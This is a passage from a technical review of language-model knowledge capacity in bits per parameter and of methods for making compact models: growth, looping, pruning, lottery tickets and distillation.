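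Networks of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. An exposure is one encounter with the fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large collection of text can include thousands of exposures to a well-known fact. The networks could also answer questions using what they had stored, so this was more than word-for-word recall.

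In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorization by training networks on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. If a token is one of 1,024 equally likely ones, specifying it takes 10 bits. If the trained network gives the right token a probability of one half, specifying it takes only 1 more bit, so the network has memorized the other 9. The total number of memorized bits rises as the dataset grows, then levels off at the network's capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits rather than 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not hold extra data.

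Two papers give lower figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found about 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, found 2.04 to 2.19 on their larger datasets.

| Experiment | What the networks had to store | Bits per parameter | At 8 billion parameters |
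|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | 2 | 2 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | 1 | 1 GB |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.785 | 0.8 GB |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random links between entities | 2.04–2.19 | 2.0–2.2 GB |

The last column is an extrapolation from much smaller networks. For example, the networks in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities have at most 6.9 million parameters.

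Some of the spread comes from what counts as stored. Morris and colleagues give credit for partial knowledge of every token, whereas Basareh and colleagues require a network to get every fact right. Song and Ye count only the answer and not the question, which helps explain their low figure. But Basareh and colleagues also count only the answer, so this can't be the whole explanation. They did, however, train for up to 40,000 exposures and tune the training settings much more thoroughly. For facts that a model can actually use, 2 bits per parameter seems a fair estimate, and 3.6 looks more like an upper figure for raw memory.

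### An apparent way around the limit

The headline result of Basareh and colleagues seems to contradict all this. Their facts are triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with the links drawn at random. For each dataset they looked for the smallest width at which a one-layer transformer could recall everything, and that width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. From 45 facts to 49,920, the best fit was

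d = 2.756 ln(F + 80.6) − 10.09

where d is the width. At the largest size, the network needed only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, the part that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The facts contained 700,000 bits, or about 150 for each of those parameters.

But every entity had its own row in the embedding table, so the table grew along with the facts. With 16,640 entities, three relations and a width of 19, the table held about 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the network. Counting all the parameters brings the capacity back to about 2.2 bits each.

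The floor doesn't seem to disappear when a network has a smaller table and stores more of its facts elsewhere. One test in the paper keeps the number of facts at 9,216 but reduces the entities from 9,216 to 96 and uses more relations instead. The required width then rises from 6 to 45. By the same method of counting, that network stores about 1.8 bits per parameter, even though three-quarters of its parameters are now outside the table.

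### What it takes to fill a network with facts

Going from 1 bit per parameter to 2 takes 20 times as much training text, because the network holds twice as many facts and each fact needs ten times as many exposures. An 8-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter could hold about 1.8 billion founding years. If each exposure is a sentence of 15 tokens, showing it each one 1,000 times would take 27 trillion tokens, nearly twice what Meta used for Llama 3. Real models probably hold their rarer facts at well below 2 bits per parameter.

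Junk text makes this worse. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model's capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold if it saw each fact 100 times, but only 1.3-fold if it saw each one 1,000 times. Putting a special marker before every useful passage cut the 20-fold loss to twofold, which suggests that starting each page with its website's name could help a model learn which sources are worth remembering. A developer can therefore get much more useful knowledge into a small model by choosing its training text carefully, even though the model's total capacity stays the same.

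In the same experiments, trained networks lost no knowledge when reduced to 8 bits per parameter, but reducing them to 4 bits cut their capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. A gigabyte of 8-bit parameters therefore held 0.25 GB of knowledge, and a gigabyte of 4-bit parameters held about 0.18 GB. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one quantization method, so a better one might change the comparison.

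They also tested a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts. It used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet an ordinary network of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge. How much a model can know therefore depends mainly on its total number of parameters.

### What released models know

Capacity experiments show how many facts a network can hold when researchers teach it little else. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which first appeared in April 2026, instead measures what released models know. It has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many ask when an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research area and one piece of work. Li left out questions whose answers can be worked out from a rule.

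In the revised version, he compared scores with known sizes for 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + constant

Ten times as many parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Differences in size account for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91).

He then added the release date to the formula, using 100 models from September 2023 to June 2026. If the Densing Law, with its doubling every three and a half months, applied to facts, scores for models of the same size should rise by 0.0129 a month, or about 15 points a year. The measured trend was +0.0013 a month (95% interval −0.0004 to +0.0033), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

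This doesn't prove that there is no gain, however. By the central estimate, a model of a given size knows as much as a model 1.3 times larger did a year earlier, and at the top of the interval the figure is 1.8 times. Both are far below the elevenfold yearly gain of the Densing Law, but a 1.8-fold gain each year would still add up over several years.

Developers' published scores on other tests show the same contrast. The table gives the average monthly change for models of a fixed size.

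| Test | Open models | Points per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | +0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | +0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 |

The SimpleQA row covers only ten models, but it is valuable because Li didn't write the questions.

### How far to trust the flat trend

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has a single author, who says AI agents produced the first version's paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review before he posted it. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found serious problems with that version. The code raised negative scores to zero although the paper said it didn't, and 131 of the questions were ambiguous or wrong, often because two researchers had the same name.

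Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The estimate in the revised paper is 4.7 trillion. Even taken at face value, its 90% interval runs from about a third to about three times that figure. Li accepted that the method can't reliably measure the size of closed models.

The time trend was much more robust. It is based only on models whose sizes are public, and it stayed close to zero when Sturb and LawrenceC accounted for differences between developers and model families and when they changed the scoring.

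The choice of questions is a harder problem to dismiss. Li sorted the questions by the smallest of six "landmark" models that answered each one correctly. He threw out about 15% of them because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong. This partly builds in the result that larger models know more, so the R² of 0.91 is probably too high. Sturb and LawrenceC dropped the open landmarks from their regression, but Li had still used those models to choose the questions. The effect on the time trend should be smaller, since that trend compares models of the same size.

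Refusals could hide real progress, because the test scores "I don't know" as zero, just like a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At one of the harder levels, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, while the older model declined 15%. If newer open models also decline more often, their scores may understate what they know. The first version of the paper deducted marks for wrong answers, which favors declining over guessing, and its trend was also flat. That makes refusals a less likely explanation for the flat trend, but doesn't rule them out.

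The trend may also be flat because few developers have a commercial reason to teach a model obscure facts, such as the year a little-known bridge opened. In Li's data, how often people view an entity's Wikipedia page predicts well whether models can recall facts about it, which suggests that models mostly learn what their training text repeats. For well-known entities, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year only 47%. Someone who needs a small model to recall a particular set of facts could repeat those facts in training and do much better than this trend suggests, up to the network's capacity.

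### Skill and stored fact

Bojie Li explains the contrast between the tests by dividing a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Better training can make the procedures and the language more compact, but not the facts. This division is conceptual. Nobody has measured how many parameters each part takes, and a single parameter may well serve more than one purpose.

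Small controlled experiments show that networks can save space when answers follow a rule, a saving that random answers don't allow. Song and Ye trained networks on half of all possible problems in division modulo a prime number, a kind of arithmetic that uses only remainders. The smallest networks that answered nearly all the problems correctly, including the unseen half, had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed just to memorize the training answers.

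Basareh and colleagues similarly found that a narrower network was enough when some facts in a dataset followed from others by a rule. For example, if a is the mother of b, and b is a parent of c, then a is the grandmother of c, so a network that uses this rule doesn't have to store the third fact separately. But the saving appeared only when they tuned the training settings thoroughly, so a poorly tuned network may waste parameters on facts it could derive.

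Longer reasoning doesn't fill in missing facts either. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode and found that reasoning gave an average gain of 2.3 points, which disappeared on the most obscure questions. Writing thousands of tokens can make up for a small model's size on a math problem, but it can't recover a date the model never stored.

### Looking facts up

A small model can look up facts it hasn't stored by searching a database or the web before responding, which researchers call retrieval. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* accepts that a model with retrieval could score well without storing the facts, and it cites work from 2023 in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts where the models' own memory failed. But none of the capacity experiments tested a model with retrieval, so they don't show how many parameters retrieval can replace.

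Retrieval moves the bits from the expensive memory beside the processor to a disk, where they take up more room. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain 20.5 billion words, and believe that these hold less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model of 7 billion parameters. That figure, under 0.7 bits a word, is a judgment rather than a measurement. At 6 bytes a word, the text itself would take about 120 GB, some 70 times as much as 14 billion bits, but it would still fit on an ordinary laptop drive.

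For each lookup, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from the earlier sections would need about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to read a passage of 2,000 tokens. This takes 0.3 seconds on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed, plus the time for the search. The passage adds 0.13 GB to the key-value cache. A task that needs a hundred lookups, each depending on the last, would take half a minute of reading, and the cache would grow to 13 GB if the model kept every passage. That is nearly all the memory left on a 32 GB gaming card after the 4-bit weights and the software are loaded.

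A founding year takes up four or five parameters in a model that has stored it, and the model can recall it without a search. It therefore makes sense for a model to store the facts it uses constantly and look up the rest. Ordinary training already produces roughly this division, because models learn frequently repeated facts best.

A small model also has to recognize when it needs to look something up, and many are bad at this. On the three most obscure levels of Bojie Li's test, when Google's smaller Gemma models didn't answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer 89–97% of the time instead of responding "I don't know". They had no search tool in that test, and training might teach them to use one. But a model that is confident in a wrong date has no cue to search for the right one, and forcing a search before every answer would add the delay even when the model could answer correctly without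 searching.

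## Experiments that start with a small network and enlarge it

A finished network needs enough parameters to store what it has learned, but training can start with fewer. In model growth, engineers train a small network, enlarge it and then train it further. They have mainly used this method to save compute, because each training step requires less computation while the network is small.

### How growth works

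The procedure usually has four steps:

1. Train a small network on part of the text.
2. Enlarge it by inserting layers, widening the existing ones or adding experts. Most of the new parameters are copies of trained ones.
3. Copy the optimizer's running averages along with the parameters, so that it doesn't have to build them up again.
4. Train the larger network on the remaining text. Copied layers start out identical, but they receive different gradients and gradually grow apart.

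Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens published Net2Net, an influential early method, in 2015. It is function-preserving, meaning the enlarged network at first gives exactly the same outputs as the small one. To widen a layer, Net2Net duplicates a unit. If the original unit passed its value on through a weight w, each of the two copies can use w/2, so the next layer receives the same sum. To add depth, Net2Net inserts a layer that passes its input on unchanged.

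In 2019, Gong and colleagues used a cruder method on BERT, an early language model. They stacked copies of the trained layers on top of the originals, so that layers 1, 2, 3 would become 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. This changes the network's outputs, so the loss jumps when the network grows, and further training has to bring it back down.

The compute saving is easy to calculate. If a network trains at a fraction s of its full size for a fraction f of the tokens, its training compute, relative to training at full size throughout, is

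fs + (1 − f)

Training a quarter-size network on half the tokens and then the full-size network on the rest takes 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.625 of the normal compute. That is a 1.6-fold saving if the final network is as good as one trained at full size throughout. If the small network is trained on a fraction f of the tokens, the method can save at most a fraction f of the normal compute, even if training the small network required no compute.

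In this example, training at full size still accounts for 80% of the arithmetic. The last stage also needs as much memory as ordinary training, so starting small only postpones the need for a large machine. At 16 bytes per parameter, a network that grows from 17.5 billion to 70 billion parameters needs 280 GB before it grows and 1,120 GB afterwards, not counting activations.

### Stacking a partly trained network

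Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, compared eight ways of enlarging a language model. They trained a network of 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, enlarged it to 1.1 billion parameters and trained it on another 97.5 billion tokens. This takes about as much compute as training the larger network from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Stacking worked best, needing a third less compute than training from scratch to reach the same loss. None of the four ways of widening the network saved compute.

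Stacking also worked on a network with 7 billion parameters that began with a quarter of its layers. It reached the same loss as ordinary training on 300 billion tokens, but used only as much compute as ordinary training uses on 194 billion, a 1.55-fold saving. Training fewer layers at the start explains very little of this, because the small stage lasted for only 10 billion tokens and saved the equivalent of 7.5 billion. The rest must come from starting the large network with trained layers, which are more useful to it than random numbers. When Du and colleagues stacked untrained layers instead, the result was similar to ordinary training.

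The saving shrank with longer training but not with larger networks. For a network of 410 million parameters, it fell from 1.53-fold after 400 billion tokens to 1.31-fold after 700 billion. Du and colleagues expect some benefit to remain after 8 trillion tokens, but they base this on extending a fitted curve to more than ten times the length of their longest run.

The small network can also train for too long before it grows. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied networks of 0.1 to 1 billion parameters and fitted

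L = A × D₁^(−p) × D₂^(−(q − r log D₁)) + E

D₁ is the number of training tokens before growth and D₂ the number after. A, p, q, r and E are positive constants. A larger D₁ gives the enlarged network a lower starting loss, but it also reduces the exponent on D₂, so additional training text lowers the loss less. A developer who enlarges an existing, heavily trained model may therefore do worse in a long training run than one who starts from scratch. Liew and Kato found the same pattern when they enlarged the network before the usual reduction in the size of the training steps.

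### Growth in large production models

Meituan, a Chinese technology company, used stacking to train LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion total parameters, of which about 27 billion are active on average. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the company's engineers first trained a 14-layer version on tens of billions of tokens. They then stacked two copies to make the final 28 layers, without resetting the learning-rate schedule or the count of training examples.

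The starting network was still large, at about 280 billion parameters, half the size of LongCat-Flash. Starting at half size also saved almost no compute directly. If the small stage used 50 billion tokens, it saved the equivalent of 25 billion, or about 0.1% of the roughly 20 trillion tokens in the first main stage of training. Meituan's purpose was to give the large network a better starting point. It reports that grown networks consistently ended up better than networks trained without growth in its experiments, but the comparison it shows is for a model with 6 billion active parameters. There is no matching run of the full model without growth.

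Developers can also grow an ordinary network by turning it into a mixture of experts, a process called upcycling. They copy the feed-forward block in a layer (the part that processes each token separately) to make several experts, then add a router that chooses which experts process each token. The copies specialize as training continues, and all of them take up memory.

Upcycling has a worse record than stacking in long training runs. Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, cites several teams, including the developers of OLMoE and Skywork-MoE, who found that after a few hundred billion tokens the upcycled networks were worse than mixtures of experts trained from scratch. Liew and Kato note that upcycling follows a scaling law similar to theirs, which would explain why the early advantage disappears. Upcycling therefore looks most useful to someone who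 already has a trained network and can do only a short second run.

### Starting with no layers at all

Bu also started with much smaller networks. One was a transformer with no layers, which has only the tables that turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens. It can't relate a token to earlier ones, so it learns little more than which tokens tend to follow which. Bu trained this network, with 0.15 billion parameters, for 80% of the training steps, then expanded it to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters. Another run began with one layer and 0.27 billion parameters. Both runs finished with a loss within 0.2% of that of a network that had all 60 layers throughout.

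Bu describes this as a roughly fivefold saving. The formula above gives about 4.6-fold for the start with no layers, because training the small network also takes some arithmetic. The small network processes 80% of the text but accounts for about 8% of the total arithmetic. The other 92% comes after the network reaches 7 billion parameters, so a cheap computer could do very little of the work.

Du and colleagues found that growing a network from one layer was worse than not growing it at all. Part of the disagreement with Bu might come from the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps. Bu kept the steps large until the last tenth of training. When Bu instead shrank them throughout, language models enlarged after about the halfway point failed to catch up. But Du and colleagues enlarged their networks early, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation. Bu also used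 a newer optimizer and settings that carry over from small networks to large ones.

Bu argues that earlier work exaggerated its savings by leaving out the compute used to train the small network. That objection doesn't apply to Du and colleagues, who say they count the compute for both the small and the enlarged network. In their 7-billion-parameter run, the small network took only about 1% of the total, so leaving it out would have made little difference.

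A better reason for caution is the length of Bu's training runs. After growth, a 12-layer network with 124 million parameters needed about 16 billion tokens, or about 130 per parameter, to catch up with an ordinary network, almost regardless of when it grew. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the entire run would last only 2.5 billion tokens, too short for the network to catch up. Bu's schedule had 600,000 steps, or roughly 320 billion tokens for this network. The fivefold saving at this size therefore applies to a network trained for far longer than usual. The 7-billion-parameter runs are more relevant to large models, but there are only two of them.

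Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, avoid the problem of overlong training. They tuned each design separately and gave it the best balance of size and text for every compute budget. They also changed the links between blocks of layers, so they report the gain from growth separately:

| Change | Saving at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Saving at 10²⁰ FLOP |
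|---|---|---|
| Growth alone | 1.09-fold | 1.16-fold |
| New links between blocks alone | 1.12-fold | 1.25-fold |
| Whole design, including extra depth | 1.30-fold | 1.55-fold |

The gain from growth is much smaller than Bu's, but it increases with scale. To test the trend, Chen and colleagues trained a larger network with roughly ten times the compute of the biggest runs used in their fit. Its loss was slightly lower than they had predicted. They estimate that an ordinary transformer would have needed 1.8 times as much compute to reach the same loss, though they didn't train one at that scale.

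This larger network started with 5 billion parameters, about two-thirds of its final 7.4 billion. Growth worked best when it happened after half to four-fifths of training. Chen and colleagues also report that the network matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about 20 times less compute. Most of that difference can't come from growth, because the two networks used different training text and, as the 1.8-fold estimate implies, other parts of the training method have improved since 2020.

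### Growing a few layers at a time

Other researchers enlarge the network in many small steps. MIDAS, which Saunshi and colleagues introduced in 2024, repeatedly copies a block of layers from the middle of the network and inserts the copy next to the original. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the MIDAS results and proposes a variant, LIDAS, that copies the exact middle layers even if they belong to two different blocks.

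LIDAS starts with a four-layer network and adds four layers at a time. A network of 360 million parameters grew to 32 layers and trained on 200 billion tokens, and one of 1.7 billion parameters grew to 24 layers and trained on 400 billion tokens. Training was 1.29 times as fast as for an ordinary network, which has all its layers from the start. At the larger size, the LIDAS network matched the ordinary network's loss of 1.96 and averaged 18.6% on simple math problems, compared with the ordinary network's 13.8%.

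The improvement in reasoning suggests that growing a network has benefits beyond saving compute. In ordinary deep networks, the later layers often contribute little. On one test of tracking the values of variables, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter network had reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown networks' accuracy kept rising through to the last layer.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, extended the comparison to 3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. They estimate that growth saved 26% of the training compute, compared with 22% for the two smaller sizes. These figures follow from the growth schedules, so the difference doesn't show that larger networks benefit more. The grown network's average loss was slightly lower than the ordinary network's, so growth still didn't reduce quality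 at 3 billion parameters.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UpLoop*, spend the saved compute instead of banking it. Their networks have 16 layers. Late in training, each token begins to pass through the middle four layers twice, so the network runs 20 layers while storing only 16. The schedule for the 370-million-parameter network was:

| Stage | Layers run | Share of tokens | Approximate share of compute |
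|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9.7% | 2% |
| 2 | 8 | 13.4% | 7% |
| 3 | 16 | 21.3% | 21% |
| 4 | 20 | 55.7% | 70% |

UpLoop uses the same total compute and number of tokens as an ordinary 16-layer network. It reached a lower loss at all three sizes tested, by 0.034 at 370 million parameters, 0.039 at 760 million and 0.035 at 1.3 billion, so the advantage was about the same at the largest size as at the smallest.

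At 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on 22 tasks rose from 23.0 to 27.5. More than half of that gain came from two variable-tracking tasks, where accuracy rose from 58% to 91% and from 67% to 91%. On three of the four tests of factual recall, UpLoop scored slightly lower than the ordinary network. The extra pass helped the network work with information in the prompt but added no parameters for storing facts. The finished network also needed about 1.2 times as much computation to run.

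Growth probably accounts for most of UpLoop's lower loss. At 370 million parameters, the ordinary network had a loss of 2.78 and UpLoop had 2.74. Liang and colleagues also trained a LIDAS network, which has no repeated layers, with the same compute and parameters. They used the compute saved by growing the network to train it on 20% more text, and it reached a loss of 2.75.

### Looped networks, which stay small

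UpLoop's last stage uses looping, in which a network passes its data through the same layers several times. Unlike copying layers, looping adds depth without adding parameters, so the finished network can stay small. But it still has to do the arithmetic for every pass, and the key-value cache doesn't shrink if each pass keeps its own keys and values.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compared looped and ordinary networks with the same layer design as their 1.7-billion-parameter model. The table's scores for factual recall and variable tracking are averages, and the variable-tracking average also includes tasks that involve copying words.

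| Layers stored | Layers run | Loss | Factual recall | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 15.1 | 33.8 |
| 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 17.3 | 35.4 |
| 12 | 24, looping the middle four | 2.05 | 17.0 | 39.9 |
| 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 18.6 | 34.6 |

Looping four layers six times worked much better than running them once. It nearly matched the full network on variable tracking while storing a sixth as many layers, but was clearly worse on loss and factual recall. Running 12 layers twice instead of once improved variable tracking but made the loss slightly worse, despite the extra computation. Looping therefore saves memory mainly on tasks that need repeated steps rather than a lot of stored knowledge.

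Chen and colleagues found that their grown networks needed about 15% more training compute to reach the same loss when they looped, sharing weights between passes, than when they used separate copies. To test looping when text is scarce, they trained networks ten times over on the same 100 million tokens, which makes networks with many parameters start to memorize the text. Adding loops then worked better than adding parameters, and matched the ordinary networks' best loss with 2.2 times less compute. A developer with little text but plenty of computing time may therefore do well with a small looped network.

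Chen and colleagues describe HRM-Text, a 1-billion-parameter model closely related to these designs. They report that it cost about $1,500 to train and performed competitively with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on reasoning benchmarks. But its developers trained it on pairs of instructions and answers, some of them synthetic, instead of ordinary text, so the result doesn't show how much the repeated computation contributed.

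The smallest example is the Tiny Recursive Model, which *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced for solving puzzles. It has about 7 million parameters, a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3-70B, and they take up 14 MB at 16 bits each. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on an abstract reasoning competition. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few examples of colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

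The network starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer and some working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the whole process up to 16 times. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that a larger predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two networks with 27 million parameters in total and scored 40.3%. Using a single network for both steps therefore cut the size by about three-quarters and slightly improved the score.

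But the Tiny Recursive Model is specialized and needs training for each kind of puzzle. It can't hold a conversation or answer questions about the world, so its score is weak evidence of how small a general model could be. It also scored only 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and much larger general models have since passed its score on ARC-AGI-1.

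## Experiments that shrink a large model

Developers can also shrink a large network by deleting some of its parameters (pruning), training a smaller network on its outputs (distillation) or storing its parameters in fewer bits (quantization). The result may run on a gaming graphics card, but someone had to train the large network first. Could the small network have reached the same performance without the large one?

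### Lottery tickets

Pruning can remove over 90% of the parameters of some image classifiers without reducing their accuracy. Yet when researchers trained the remaining small network from scratch, it usually did worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, traced this to the random values that parameters have before training. Their procedure was:

1. Give a network random parameters and save a copy of them.
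2. Train the network.
3. Delete the parameters closest to zero, for example the smallest 20%.
4. Reset the remaining parameters to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller network.

They tried this on a network of 266,000 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits. With 21% of its parameters left, the network reached its best validation loss 38% sooner than the full one. With only 3.6% left, it still did about as well as the full network. But when they gave the 21% network new random starting values, it took 2.5 times as long to train and was half a percentage point less accurate. They call a small network that succeeds a winning ticket, because its starting values happened to suit it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they found winning tickets with 10–20% of the original parameters or fewer.

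So a large network can contain a small one that trains well by itself. The trouble is that this method only reveals which parameters to keep after the large network has finished training. At 20% per round, getting down to 3.5% takes 15 rounds. The rounds get smaller, so on hardware that skips deleted parameters, the search would need as much arithmetic as

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.8

full training runs. On ordinary hardware it takes about 15. Frankle and Carbin gave this cost as their reason for not trying ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

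The method also failed on two deeper networks at their usual learning rates. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) fixed this by rewinding the parameters to their values from 0.1–7% of the way through training. On ImageNet, they removed 70% of the parameters of the ResNet-50 network without losing accuracy (the paper's abstract gives 80%). This is weaker support for a small start, because the small network begins with parameters that were already trained briefly as part of the large one.

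Starting values matter less when the cut is moderate. Frankle and Carbin confirmed an earlier finding that one image network with 20 million parameters could lose up to 80% of them and still train to full accuracy after the remaining ones were given new random values. The network probably had far more parameters than it needed.

### Pruned language models against direct training

The first evidence from language models favored starting with a large model. For *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020), Li, Wallace and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an early language model, in many sizes for the same time, about 12 days each. They then fine-tuned the models and compressed them to fit various memory budgets. At most budgets, a heavily compressed large model was more accurate than a lightly compressed small one. Removing 30–40% of the weights and storing the rest in 6–8 bits worked especially well.

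Networks of every size in the comparison trained for the same amount of time, so longer training doesn't explain the large networks' better results. But the training text had only 3.4 billion words, and the small networks may have had little left to learn from it. The work also predates Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

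Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more modern test in *Small LLMs*. They trained a network with the same design as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it and trained the rest on another 50 billion. They compared the result with networks of the same size and shape (about 4.5 billion parameters) that started from random values. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

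| What the pruning method removes | Direct training, 50 billion tokens | Pruning, 250 billion in total | Direct training, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Width (Minitron) | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Width (FLAP) | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Layers, width and attention heads | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

If a trained large model already exists, pruning it is clearly better than training a new small model on 50 billion tokens. Most of that advantage disappears when the new model is trained on all 250 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps its lead only when it removes individual weights, but in their results, two of the four methods that remove whole parts of the network also stay slightly ahead.

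The comparison favors pruning because it matches tokens rather than compute. By the 6ND rule, training the 8-billion-parameter network and then the pruned one takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training the small network directly on the same text. With equal compute, direct training could use about 400 billion tokens.

Removing individual weights also helps least on a small machine. It leaves scattered zeros, and on the Google chips that Xu and colleagues used, the pruned network ran no faster than the full one. (Some NVIDIA chips can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern.) When they removed 81% of the parameters, pruning had almost no advantage over direct training on 50 billion tokens. Starting from a large model seems to save training text, but it doesn't seem necessary for producing a compact network that ordinary hardware can run efficiently.

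### A smaller finish from a larger start

Pruning can also happen during training. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tried more than 80 combinations of schedules, pruning levels and training lengths, with networks that started at 58 to 468 million parameters. The best general schedule trained the full network for the first quarter of the compute, pruned it gradually over the next half and trained what was left for the last quarter. Schedules that started pruning at the first step or waited until halfway did worse.

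They found that the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues still predicts the final loss if the number of parameters is averaged over the whole run:

L = E + A/N̄^a + B/D^b

N̄ is the network's average size over training. A network that starts above this average and ends below it should reach the same loss as an ordinary network that stays at that average size throughout. At the highest pruning level tested, 80%, the average was about 40% of the starting size and the final size was 20%. The finished network was therefore about half the size of an ordinary one with the same loss, for the same theoretical training compute.

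In a larger test, a network that started with 1.14 billion parameters and was cut to half that size finished with a reported perplexity of 2.44. An ordinary network with 1.34 times as many parameters as the shrunken one finished at 2.46. Both figures look like losses rather than perplexities. The two networks also had nearly identical average scores on five benchmarks.

Pruning is difficult on a small machine because the network has to start large. Jin and colleagues calculate how to reach a loss of 1.89 with the least total compute if the model will then process 100 trillion tokens for its users. An ordinary network should have 23.5 billion parameters. A network pruned by 80% should end with 14 billion, and training and running it takes 31% less compute in total. But it must start with 70 billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs 1,120 GB of memory at the start of training, compared with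 376 GB for the ordinary network.

Those sizes go far beyond the experiments, and the saving is still theoretical. The team's software set deleted weights to zero but kept computing with them, so the actual training compute at 80% pruning could be up to five times the reported figure. The averaging rule also can't hold for every change in size. Bu's network in the previous section averaged about 1.5 billion parameters over its run, yet it nearly matched a network that had 7 billion throughout. Growing late seems to waste much less of the final network's capacity than the average suggests.

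### Learning from a teacher

Distillation trains a small network (the student) to match the probabilities that a large language model (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. The student doesn't reuse any of the teacher's parameters. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. In the sentence "She poured herself a cup of tea", that token is "tea", but the teacher's probabilities also show that "coffee" would have been a good guess and "gravel" a bad one.

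Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their formula has the form

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^a + B/D_S^b)^c

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's size, and D_S is the number of tokens in the distillation run. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on how that compares with the loss the student would reach by direct training. The teacher's size and training text affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

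A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, because its predictions are harder for the student to imitate. Past some point the second effect outweighs the first, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and it means the strongest available model is not always the best teacher for a very small network.

When the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation beats direct training at moderate budgets of text or compute. With enough of either, direct training always does as well, although the amount needed grows with the size of the student. A teacher therefore reduces the training a small network needs to reach a given loss, but doesn't enable it to reach a loss that it could never reach alone.

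The result changes when the teacher's costs count. With the usual approximations, the total compute is

C ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T

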